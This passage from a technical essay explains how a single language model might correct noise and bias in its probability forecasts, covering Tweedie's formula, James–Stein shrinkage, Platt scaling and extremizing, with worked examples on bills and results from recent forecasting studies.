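A reading of 73%, or log-odds of about 1, is about 20 times as likely to come from the upper cluster as from the lower one, so the model should raise it, away from both 50% and the base rate. The model should lower a reading of 99.3%, because it is beyond the upper cluster. A linear correction in log-odds would have R = 10/11 for these questions and lower the 73% to 68% after averaging, which is 15 points too low.

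Noise correction therefore moves a credence toward wherever nearby seed averages are most common, which need not be toward 50% or the base rate. This doesn't justify extremizing every credence, since the same calculation moves the 99.3% inward, and the best straight line across all the questions still has a slope below 1. But a model whose questions mostly have near-certain answers, such as whether well-documented events took place, should check the shape of its histogram before shrinking its intermediate credences.

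Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, compares the two methods on data from a study of the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. For a gene with a measured difference of 4, the James–Stein estimate was 0.90, while Tweedie's formula gave 2.56. Most genes showed no real difference, so the James–Stein straight line shrank every measurement heavily, including those of the few genes with large differences. Tweedie's formula could shrink the small measurements almost to zero without shrinking the large ones as much.

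The method suits a lone model because it needs only the noise level and a large supply of the model's own answers, without siblings or outcomes. A model can produce thousands of answers, but they have to be to questions like the one at hand. Efron's curve relied on all 6,033 genes, while James and Stein's formula was designed for perhaps 20 cases. The slope is hardest to estimate where readings are rare. For probabilities, that often includes the extremes, where a correction may matter most. James and colleagues deal with this by fitting a smooth curve for the correction directly, without dividing by an estimated density.

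Tweedie's formula gives only the mean of the log-odds, so the averaging step needs a variance as well. That comes from how fast the slope changes:

s² = σ² + σ⁴ × (rate of change of the slope at x)

At 73%, this is 0.91, and the shortcut for averaging again gives 83%.

James and colleagues also adapt the formula to work on probabilities. They assume that readings for an event with true probability p average p and have variance p(1 − p)γ/(1 + γ), where γ now stands for the amount of noise. Their corrected probability is

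p̃ + γ [ p̃(1 − p̃) × slope + 1 − 2p̃ ]

where p̃ is the reading and the slope is that of the log density of the readings. This fits the original definition of the seed average, as a mean of probabilities, and needs no averaging step. If γ is 0.04 and the model uses all credences equally often, the slope is zero, and a reading of 90% becomes 87%. In their own simulation, bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.1% defaulted 0.4% of the time, although the estimates were unbiased for every bond. An error of 0.3 points barely affects a Brier score, but an investor who wanted only very safe bonds would have taken four times the intended risk.

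### Noise that differs between questions

If the size of the noise depends on the question, each question gets its own R:

Rᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

Suppose the seed noise is 0.5 for bills that newspapers covered well and 1.0 for obscure ones, with the same centre and spread for both. A 90% reading then becomes 86% for a well-covered bill and 75% for an obscure one. The correction can also reverse the order of two credences, as when a well-covered bill falls from 88% to 84% and an obscure one falls from 92% to 78%. Separate noise levels can therefore improve both calibration and the ranking of bills by how likely they are to pass, whereas a single R can improve only calibration because it never changes the order of the credences.

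Yuan and colleagues tested a version of this on GPT-5.1, estimating each question's noise from ten repeated runs. This improved the Brier score by 1.6%, compared with 0.9% when they assumed equal noise within each cluster. A single model could estimate its sampling noise the same way, but for seed noise it would need outside measurements or a perturbation method. Estimating noise for a few broad classes of questions is probably safer than estimating it for each question, because a badly estimated σᵢ can do more harm than an average one.

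Sometimes the model won't know which class a bill belongs to. It should then average the answers for the possible noise levels, weighting each by how likely that level is given the reading. Suppose noise of 0.5, which gives 86%, and noise of 1.0, which gives 75%, were equally likely beforehand. A reading as far from the centre as 90% is about 1.3 times as likely under the larger noise, so the weights become 43% and 57%, and the answer is about 80%. This is less than a point from the result with equal weights, but the difference grows for more extreme readings.

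### How much of the benefit of siblings this recovers

Write v for the variance of seed noise in probabilities. A lone credence has an expected squared error of v around the seed average. After shrinking by R, the expected squared error is Rv, a standard result that Brennan gives for test scores. Shrinking therefore saves (1 − R)v. An unlimited number of siblings would reveal the seed average and save the whole of v, so

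share of the possible saving that shrinking recovers = 1 − R

With R = 0.75 and v = 0.01, averaging with unlimited siblings would lower the Brier score by 0.01, and shrinking lowers it by 0.0025. Averaging K models without shrinking achieves a fraction 1 − 1/K of the reduction from unlimited siblings, so shrinking lowers the score as much as averaging 1/R models. At R = 0.75, that is 1.33 models, or the original plus a third of a sibling. Training one sibling and averaging the two models' probabilities would lower the score by 0.005, twice as much as shrinking does.

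Shrinking helps good recipes less than bad ones. When R is 0.9, there is little noise to remove, and shrinking removes only a tenth of it. Shrinking worked so well in the baseball data because R was very low. The formula predicts a 79% reduction in error there, against the 72% observed, and part of the gap must be luck in the later season, which no estimate could remove.

The forecasts of Yuan and colleagues allow a rough check of the theory on a language model, though their noise comes from repeated runs instead of different seeds. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0100. Since that removes nine tenths of the noise, averaging unlimited runs would have lowered the score by about 0.0111. Shrinking with equal noise lowered it by 0.0013, or 12% of the 0.0111, and shrinking with separate noise levels lowered it by 0.0025, or 22%. If the theory held exactly, R would be around 0.8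 or 0.9, which is plausible, but their poor choice of centre could also have limited the improvement.

Shared error changes how far the single model should move its credences, because its best slope is R times the best slope for the seed average. The table uses R = 0.75, v = 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 in the single model's credences. Gains are reductions in Brier score. In every row, averaging unlimited siblings would gain 0.0100 before any recalibration of the average.

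| Slope for the seed average | Best slope for the single model | Gain from the best slope | Gain from using R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0064 | 0.0055 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | −0.0005 |
| 1.33 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.0025 |

In the first row, the single model gains more than you would expect from 1 − R, because the same slope also corrects overconfidence that its siblings would have shared.

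In log-odds, shared error that varies from bill to bill acts like extra noise. In the quieter case, the seed noise is 0.5 and the seed averages have a spread of 1.5. If part of that spread is shared error with a standard deviation of 0.75, unrelated to what the evidence supports, the useful variance is 2.25 − 0.56, or 1.69, out of a total of 2.5. The model should then keep 0.675 of the distance from the centre instead of 0.9, which moves the 90% bill to 75% instead of 86%. This change is as large as the one from doubling the seed noise, but the shared error doesn't alter how much siblings disagree.

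## Fitting and testing the correction on resolved questions

The shrinking formulas require an estimate of the seed noise and assume that the average across seeds is calibrated. A single model with a record of resolved questions doesn't need either, because it can fit the correction directly by comparing its past credences with the outcomes.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The usual method is Platt scaling, which John Platt described in 1999. It fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

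corrected log-odds = a × (model's log-odds) + b

The best slope a and intercept b minimize log loss on the resolved questions. A slope below 1 moves credences toward 50%, and a slope above 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%. The intercept raises or lowers every credence, which corrects a general tendency to be too low or too high. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the credences need no correction. Temperature scaling is the same method without the intercept, with a = 1/T.

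The slope a and intercept b determine a centre, the credence that the correction leaves unchanged. Its log-odds are b/(1 − a). With a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of −0.21, the centre is 30%, and the correction lowers a credence of 90% to 81%.

Given enough outcomes, Platt scaling would find the corrections for the running example without anyone measuring the seed noise. For noise of 0.5, the fitted slope would be about 0.86 and the correction would turn 90% into 86%. For noise of 1.0, the slope would be about 0.61 and 90% would become 75%.

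A slope without an intercept can fail badly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Multiplying log-odds by a positive factor can't move a credence across 50%, so no positive slope could turn 62% into 10%, but an intercept of about −2.6 could. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time, while answering 10% every time would have scored 0.093. Its credences were still useful for ranking, since a conjecture it resolved had a higher credence than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

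*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure in eight of 22 combinations of model and task, where the fitted temperature rose to the highest value the search allowed. For one model with a billion parameters, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 69 percentage points to 26, and adding an intercept cut it to 3.

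Fits with similar slopes can give very different corrections. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted a slope and an intercept to a small model's credences that its own answers to maths questions were right. Three of the fits had slopes between 0.53 and 0.57, which all indicate shrinking. But because the intercepts differed, one fit turns a credence of 90% into 84% and another into 38%.

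### What goes into the slope

Seed noise and shared error both lower the best slope. Hedging, which means giving credences closer to the middle than the evidence supports, raises it. Suppose the log-odds that the evidence supports have variance T across questions, shared error adds variance E, and seed noise adds σ². The recipe then multiplies every distance from the centre by a hedging factor c. If these sources of variation are independent, the best slope is roughly

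a = (1/c) × T / (T + E + σ²)

This leaves out the averaging step, which lowers the slope a little more. The table uses T = 2.25, as in the running example.

| Seed noise before hedging | Shared error | Hedging factor c | Spread across siblings | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.38 |

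Outcomes can show whether a model should shrink or extremize its credences without identifying the cause. A slope of 0.90 can come from seed noise, from shared error, or from a large amount of noise that hedging partly offsets. The difference between siblings is not enough to determine the direction of the correction. Siblings differ by 0.5 in both the first and last rows, but the first model should shrink its credences and the last should extremize them.

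The cause matters only if the model starts answering different kinds of question or answering in a different way. If the developers of the model in the last row retrain it to stop hedging, its best slope falls from 1.38 to 0.69, and the old correction would make it badly overconfident. Averaging repeated answers also changes the slope, so a model that will correct averaged answers should fit the slope to them.

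### Whether language models hedge

According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models hedge toward 50%, probably because they are trained on human ratings of their answers. In the first of its two examples, o3, the OpenAI model behind the system, gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. But o3 had noted that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable answer and not clearly a hedge.

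The second example is better. o3 was asked whether a swimming record would stand unbroken for the next month, and it estimated that such a record has a 0.13% chance of being broken in a typical week. It then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Some allowance made sense even here, because the month included the Paris Olympics.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches. Each agent's favourites won more often than it predicted, and the agents' average calibration errors ranged from 7 to 12 percentage points. However, favourites also won more often than the bookmaker's odds implied, so part of the gap may be luck rather than underconfidence. The agents mostly picked the same teams, so their results are closer to one test than four.

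*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found instead that all the models it tested were overconfident on yes-or-no questions about future science. Some of this overconfidence came from a bias toward one answer. GPT-4o was biased toward "no", so it answered 19% of the original questions correctly and 77% of the altered versions. A correction for that model would need an intercept as well as a slope.

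A general belief that language models hedge is a poor reason to extremize a particular model's credences. That decision should be based on outcomes for the kind of question the model will face.

### Extremizing the average of ten runs

*AIA Forecaster* tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which draws its forecasting questions from prediction markets and public data. It applied each correction to the average of ten runs.

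| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, with a straight-line correction on probabilities | 0.1119 |
| Average, with a slope fitted to another question set | 0.1104 |
| Average, with log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, with a slope fitted to the same questions | 0.1071 |

For the straight line and the last row, the developers left out each question in turn, fitted the correction to the rest, and applied it to the question they had left out. The slope from another question set gave only about half the improvement shown in the last row. It also did worse than √3, which nobody had fitted to forecasts. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function, lost even more of its improvement when transferred. It scored 0.1097 when fitted to the same questions and 0.1134 when fitted to the other set,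 hardly better than no correction.

These are averages of ten runs, but all ten runs came from the same trained model and share its seed noise, so they are directly relevant to a single model that averages its own repeated answers. In this case, the averages should have been farther from 50%. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the median forecasts of a group of expert human forecasters.

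Averaging probably accounts for little of that factor. The improvement from averaging ten runs, 0.0042, is nine tenths of the variance between runs. That variance was therefore about 0.0047, which is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. (Another comparison in the same report gives 0.1199 for a single forecast, which would make the variance about 0.0066.) If single runs had been calibrated and their log-odds had varied about as much as in the running example, the average would have needed a factor of only about 1.1. Most of the underconfidence must already have been in the single runs, because their hedging outweighed both seed noise and shared error.

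The factor may still be too large for questions about bills, because ForecastBench contains many questions with nearly certain answers, for which almost any move away from 50% helps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, for some of ForecastBench's question types, swimming records survive 99% of the time and a new vaccine almost never arrives by the deadline, while share prices rise 58% of the time. But easy questions can't explain the whole result, because the largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

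### Correcting a single run

Yuan and colleagues ran the closest direct comparison of shrinking and extremizing for a single forecast. They started from one GPT-5.1 run per question, with a Brier score of 0.1517. When testing shrinkage, they moved each forecast toward the mean of a cluster of about seven related questions, except where the table gives another centre.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
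|---|---|
| Multiply log-odds by √3 | 1.68% worse |
| Shrink log-odds | 2.31% worse |
| Shrink probabilities (James–Stein) | 0.88% better |
| Shrink probabilities toward zero | 1.21% better |
| Shrink probabilities, with separate noise for each question | 1.64% better |
| Average ten runs | 6.57% better |

The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which forecasts the researchers extremized. One gives a formula for a single run, while another refers to an "ensemble mean". The consistency scores show that it must have been a single run. Yuan and colleagues measured how often, and by how much, forecasts gave a broad event a lower probability than a narrower event within it. The average violation was 0.0086 for the ten-run average and 0.0196 after extremizing. Multiplying log-odds by √3 can't widen the gap between two probabilities by more than a factor of √3, so extremizing the ten-run average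 could have raised its average violation to 0.0150 at most.

The variance between GPT-5.1 runs, calculated as for the o3 system, was about 0.0111, more than twice the o3 system's. This corresponds to a typical difference of 10.5 percentage points. Near 50%, multiplying log-odds by √3 triples the variance between runs. This adds about 0.022 to the expected squared error of a single run, but only 0.002 to that of a ten-run average. The same factor can therefore help an average and hurt a single run, even if the model hedges equally in both.

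But this doesn't show that the single runs were overconfident. By the same halfway rule as for straight-line corrections, multiplying by √3 (about 1.73) worsens the score whenever the best factor is below about 1.4, so a smaller factor might have helped. If the runs had been calibrated, the √3 rule would have worsened the Brier score by 0.005 to 0.014 on forecasts between 60% and 90%. The actual change over all the questions was 0.0025, though near-certain forecasts, which hardly move, would have reduced that average.

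Chance could also explain a change this size. The overall score gives 243 market questions as much weight as 1,344 questions from data series, so its standard error is probably about 0.002. An improvement like the 5.6% in the o3 system looks unlikely for these single runs, but a small improvement or loss is possible. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their own method's improvements over the raw forecasts were significant, but they did not test these smaller changes.

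The evidence for shrinking has a different weakness. Each cluster mean includes the forecast for the event's own opposite. If the model gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing, the two average 50% whatever the base rate is. If a separate run gives the bill a 30% chance of failing, that is a reason to lower the 90%, but it raises the cluster mean and therefore the corrected forecast. The small improvement might also have come from something other than correcting noise. For example, if the forecasts were biased toward "yes", shrinking toward zero would have helped by lowering them all, and the right correction would have been an intercept.

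Murphy's results also give little support for shrinking forecasts more on noisy questions. Murphy averaged the log-odds from five runs and tried shrinking the average further toward zero when the runs disagreed more. No shrinkage at all did best in cross-validation, which tests each setting on questions left out of the fit. However, averaging had already removed most of the sampling noise, and the options did not include extremizing.

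Yuan and colleagues improved the forecasts much more by training a small language model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning for each cluster of questions and revise the probabilities. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. When the small model was given the probabilities but not the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A model that can reread its evidence may therefore improve its forecasts more by rereading than by applying any correction to the probabilities alone.

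### Noise that shows up without outcomes

The same forecasts allow a second estimate of the noise that uses no outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. For single GPT-5.1 runs, the mean squared difference between the sum and 100% was 0.0468, which is a root-mean-square difference of about 22 percentage points. For ten-run averages, the mean squared difference was 0.0112. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the noise variance from both forecasts, so the mean variance of a single-run forecast is (0.0468 − 0.0112)/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.020.

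This is higher than the 0.0111 estimated from Brier scores, which covered only the original questions. The forecasts for the opposites were evidently noisier, and their Brier score was worse, at 0.176.

Averaging unlimited runs would remove sampling noise but still leave a squared departure of about 0.007, a typical gap of 8.5 percentage points. This remainder may include seed noise, if training with another seed would have changed how the model reads one wording but not the other, but it may equally be an error that all siblings share. Also, a seed that raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount does not change the sum. A single model can therefore use the check to find inconsistent answers, but not to measure its seed noise.

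### Different corrections for different questions

A single slope and intercept can be right on average and wrong for every type of question. Murphy reports that one forecasting system was overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. (In the main version of the system, a simple statistical model answered the DBnomics questions.)

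Murphy's correction used one slope for all sources and a separate intercept for each. It can therefore correct a bias toward yes or no on each source, but it can't shrink the credences on one source while extremizing them on another. The correction produced no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 without market prices, ordinary Platt scaling improved accuracy by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and using separate intercepts raised the gain to 1.8.

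Separate slopes need more data. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, fit a slope and an intercept for each source, then pull both toward the values for all sources together. With n outcomes from a source, the weight on its own fit is

n / (n + 50)

Suppose the overall slope is 0.9 and 25 resolved tax bills suggest a slope of 0.6. The tax bills get a weight of one third, so their slope becomes 0.8. With 150 tax bills, the weight would be three quarters and the slope 0.675. Until 150 questions have resolved across all sources, the method makes no correction.

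Tiwari and colleagues used this method on forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, not on a language model's own forecasts, and they don't report the fitted slopes. The method would suit a lone model because it corrects each type of question separately without relying heavily on a few outcomes. The constant of 50 is a choice, and a smaller one might be better for a model that answers very different types of question.

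### Signs of a wrong correction

A slope fitted to too few outcomes is unreliable. If log-odds are as spread out as in the running example, its standard error is roughly 2/√n, or 0.2 with 100 outcomes and 0.1 with 400. A slope of 0.61, as in the noisier case, would be clearly below 1 after about 70 outcomes, but a slope of 0.86 would take about 800. If the slope is below 1 when fitted to half of the questions and above 1 when fitted to the other half, there may be too few outcomes.

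Chance errors in the slope and intercept also reduce accuracy, adding about 0.3/n to the expected Brier score on new questions, or 0.003 with 100 outcomes. The right correction would lower the score by about 0.007 in the noisier case, which makes fitting worthwhile, but by less than 0.001 in the quieter one. A model with few outcomes can start with a slope based on published repeat runs and gradually replace it with the fitted slope, as in the weighting by Tiwari and colleagues.

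Related outcomes provide less evidence than independent ones. Murphy's 791 outcomes came from only 355 questions, because some questions resolved on several dates. Murphy tested the calibration by leaving out one forecast at a time, so the fitting data could still include forecasts on the same question for other dates. Murphy warns that the results may therefore be optimistic. When a model tests its correction on forecasts about bills, it should leave out all the forecasts on the same bill together.

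The slope is easier to test than the change in Brier score. In the quieter case, it would take about 800 outcomes to show that the slope is below 1, but about 6,000 to confirm that the correction lowers the score. If the score doesn't visibly improve over a few hundred questions, that is therefore weak evidence against a small correction.

A correction that worked on last year's bills may fail after an election or a change in the rules. The o3 system lost about half the benefit of a fitted slope when the slope came from another question set. To check for this, a model can correct its past forecasts in date order, as Tiwari and colleagues do, using only the outcomes known at the time of each forecast. If the correction helps on early questions and hurts on recent ones, the questions have probably changed. If the slope stays stable while the intercept drifts, this suggests that the base rate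 has moved but the model still tells likely bills from unlikely ones about as well as before.

The corrected credences can look calibrated overall even if the centre is wrong for some classes of bill, because errors in different classes can cancel out. In the earlier example, a model shrank a government bill from 60% to 50% when it should have raised it to 65%. If 65% of the government bills corrected to 50% pass, but fewer than half of the other bills corrected to 50% do, the two classes need different centres. Comparing pass rates by class is more reliable than using the centre implied by the fit, b/(1 − a). When the slope a is close to 1, a small error in a or b moves that centre a long way, and any tilt in the original credences also moves it.

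**Correcting twice.** If a correction worked, a new fit to the corrected credences should give a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. If the right slope was 0.75 but the developers and the model each applied it, the credences would keep only 56% of their original distance from the centre, and the new fit would give a slope of 1.33. *MARS* (2026) uses Platt scaling in this way to undo excessive shrinkage in a predictor whose training method pulls its probabilities toward 50%.

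The second fit has to use outcomes that were not used in the first. Fitting Platt scaling again to the corrected probabilities on the same data always gives a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0, even if the correction does badly on the next hundred bills.
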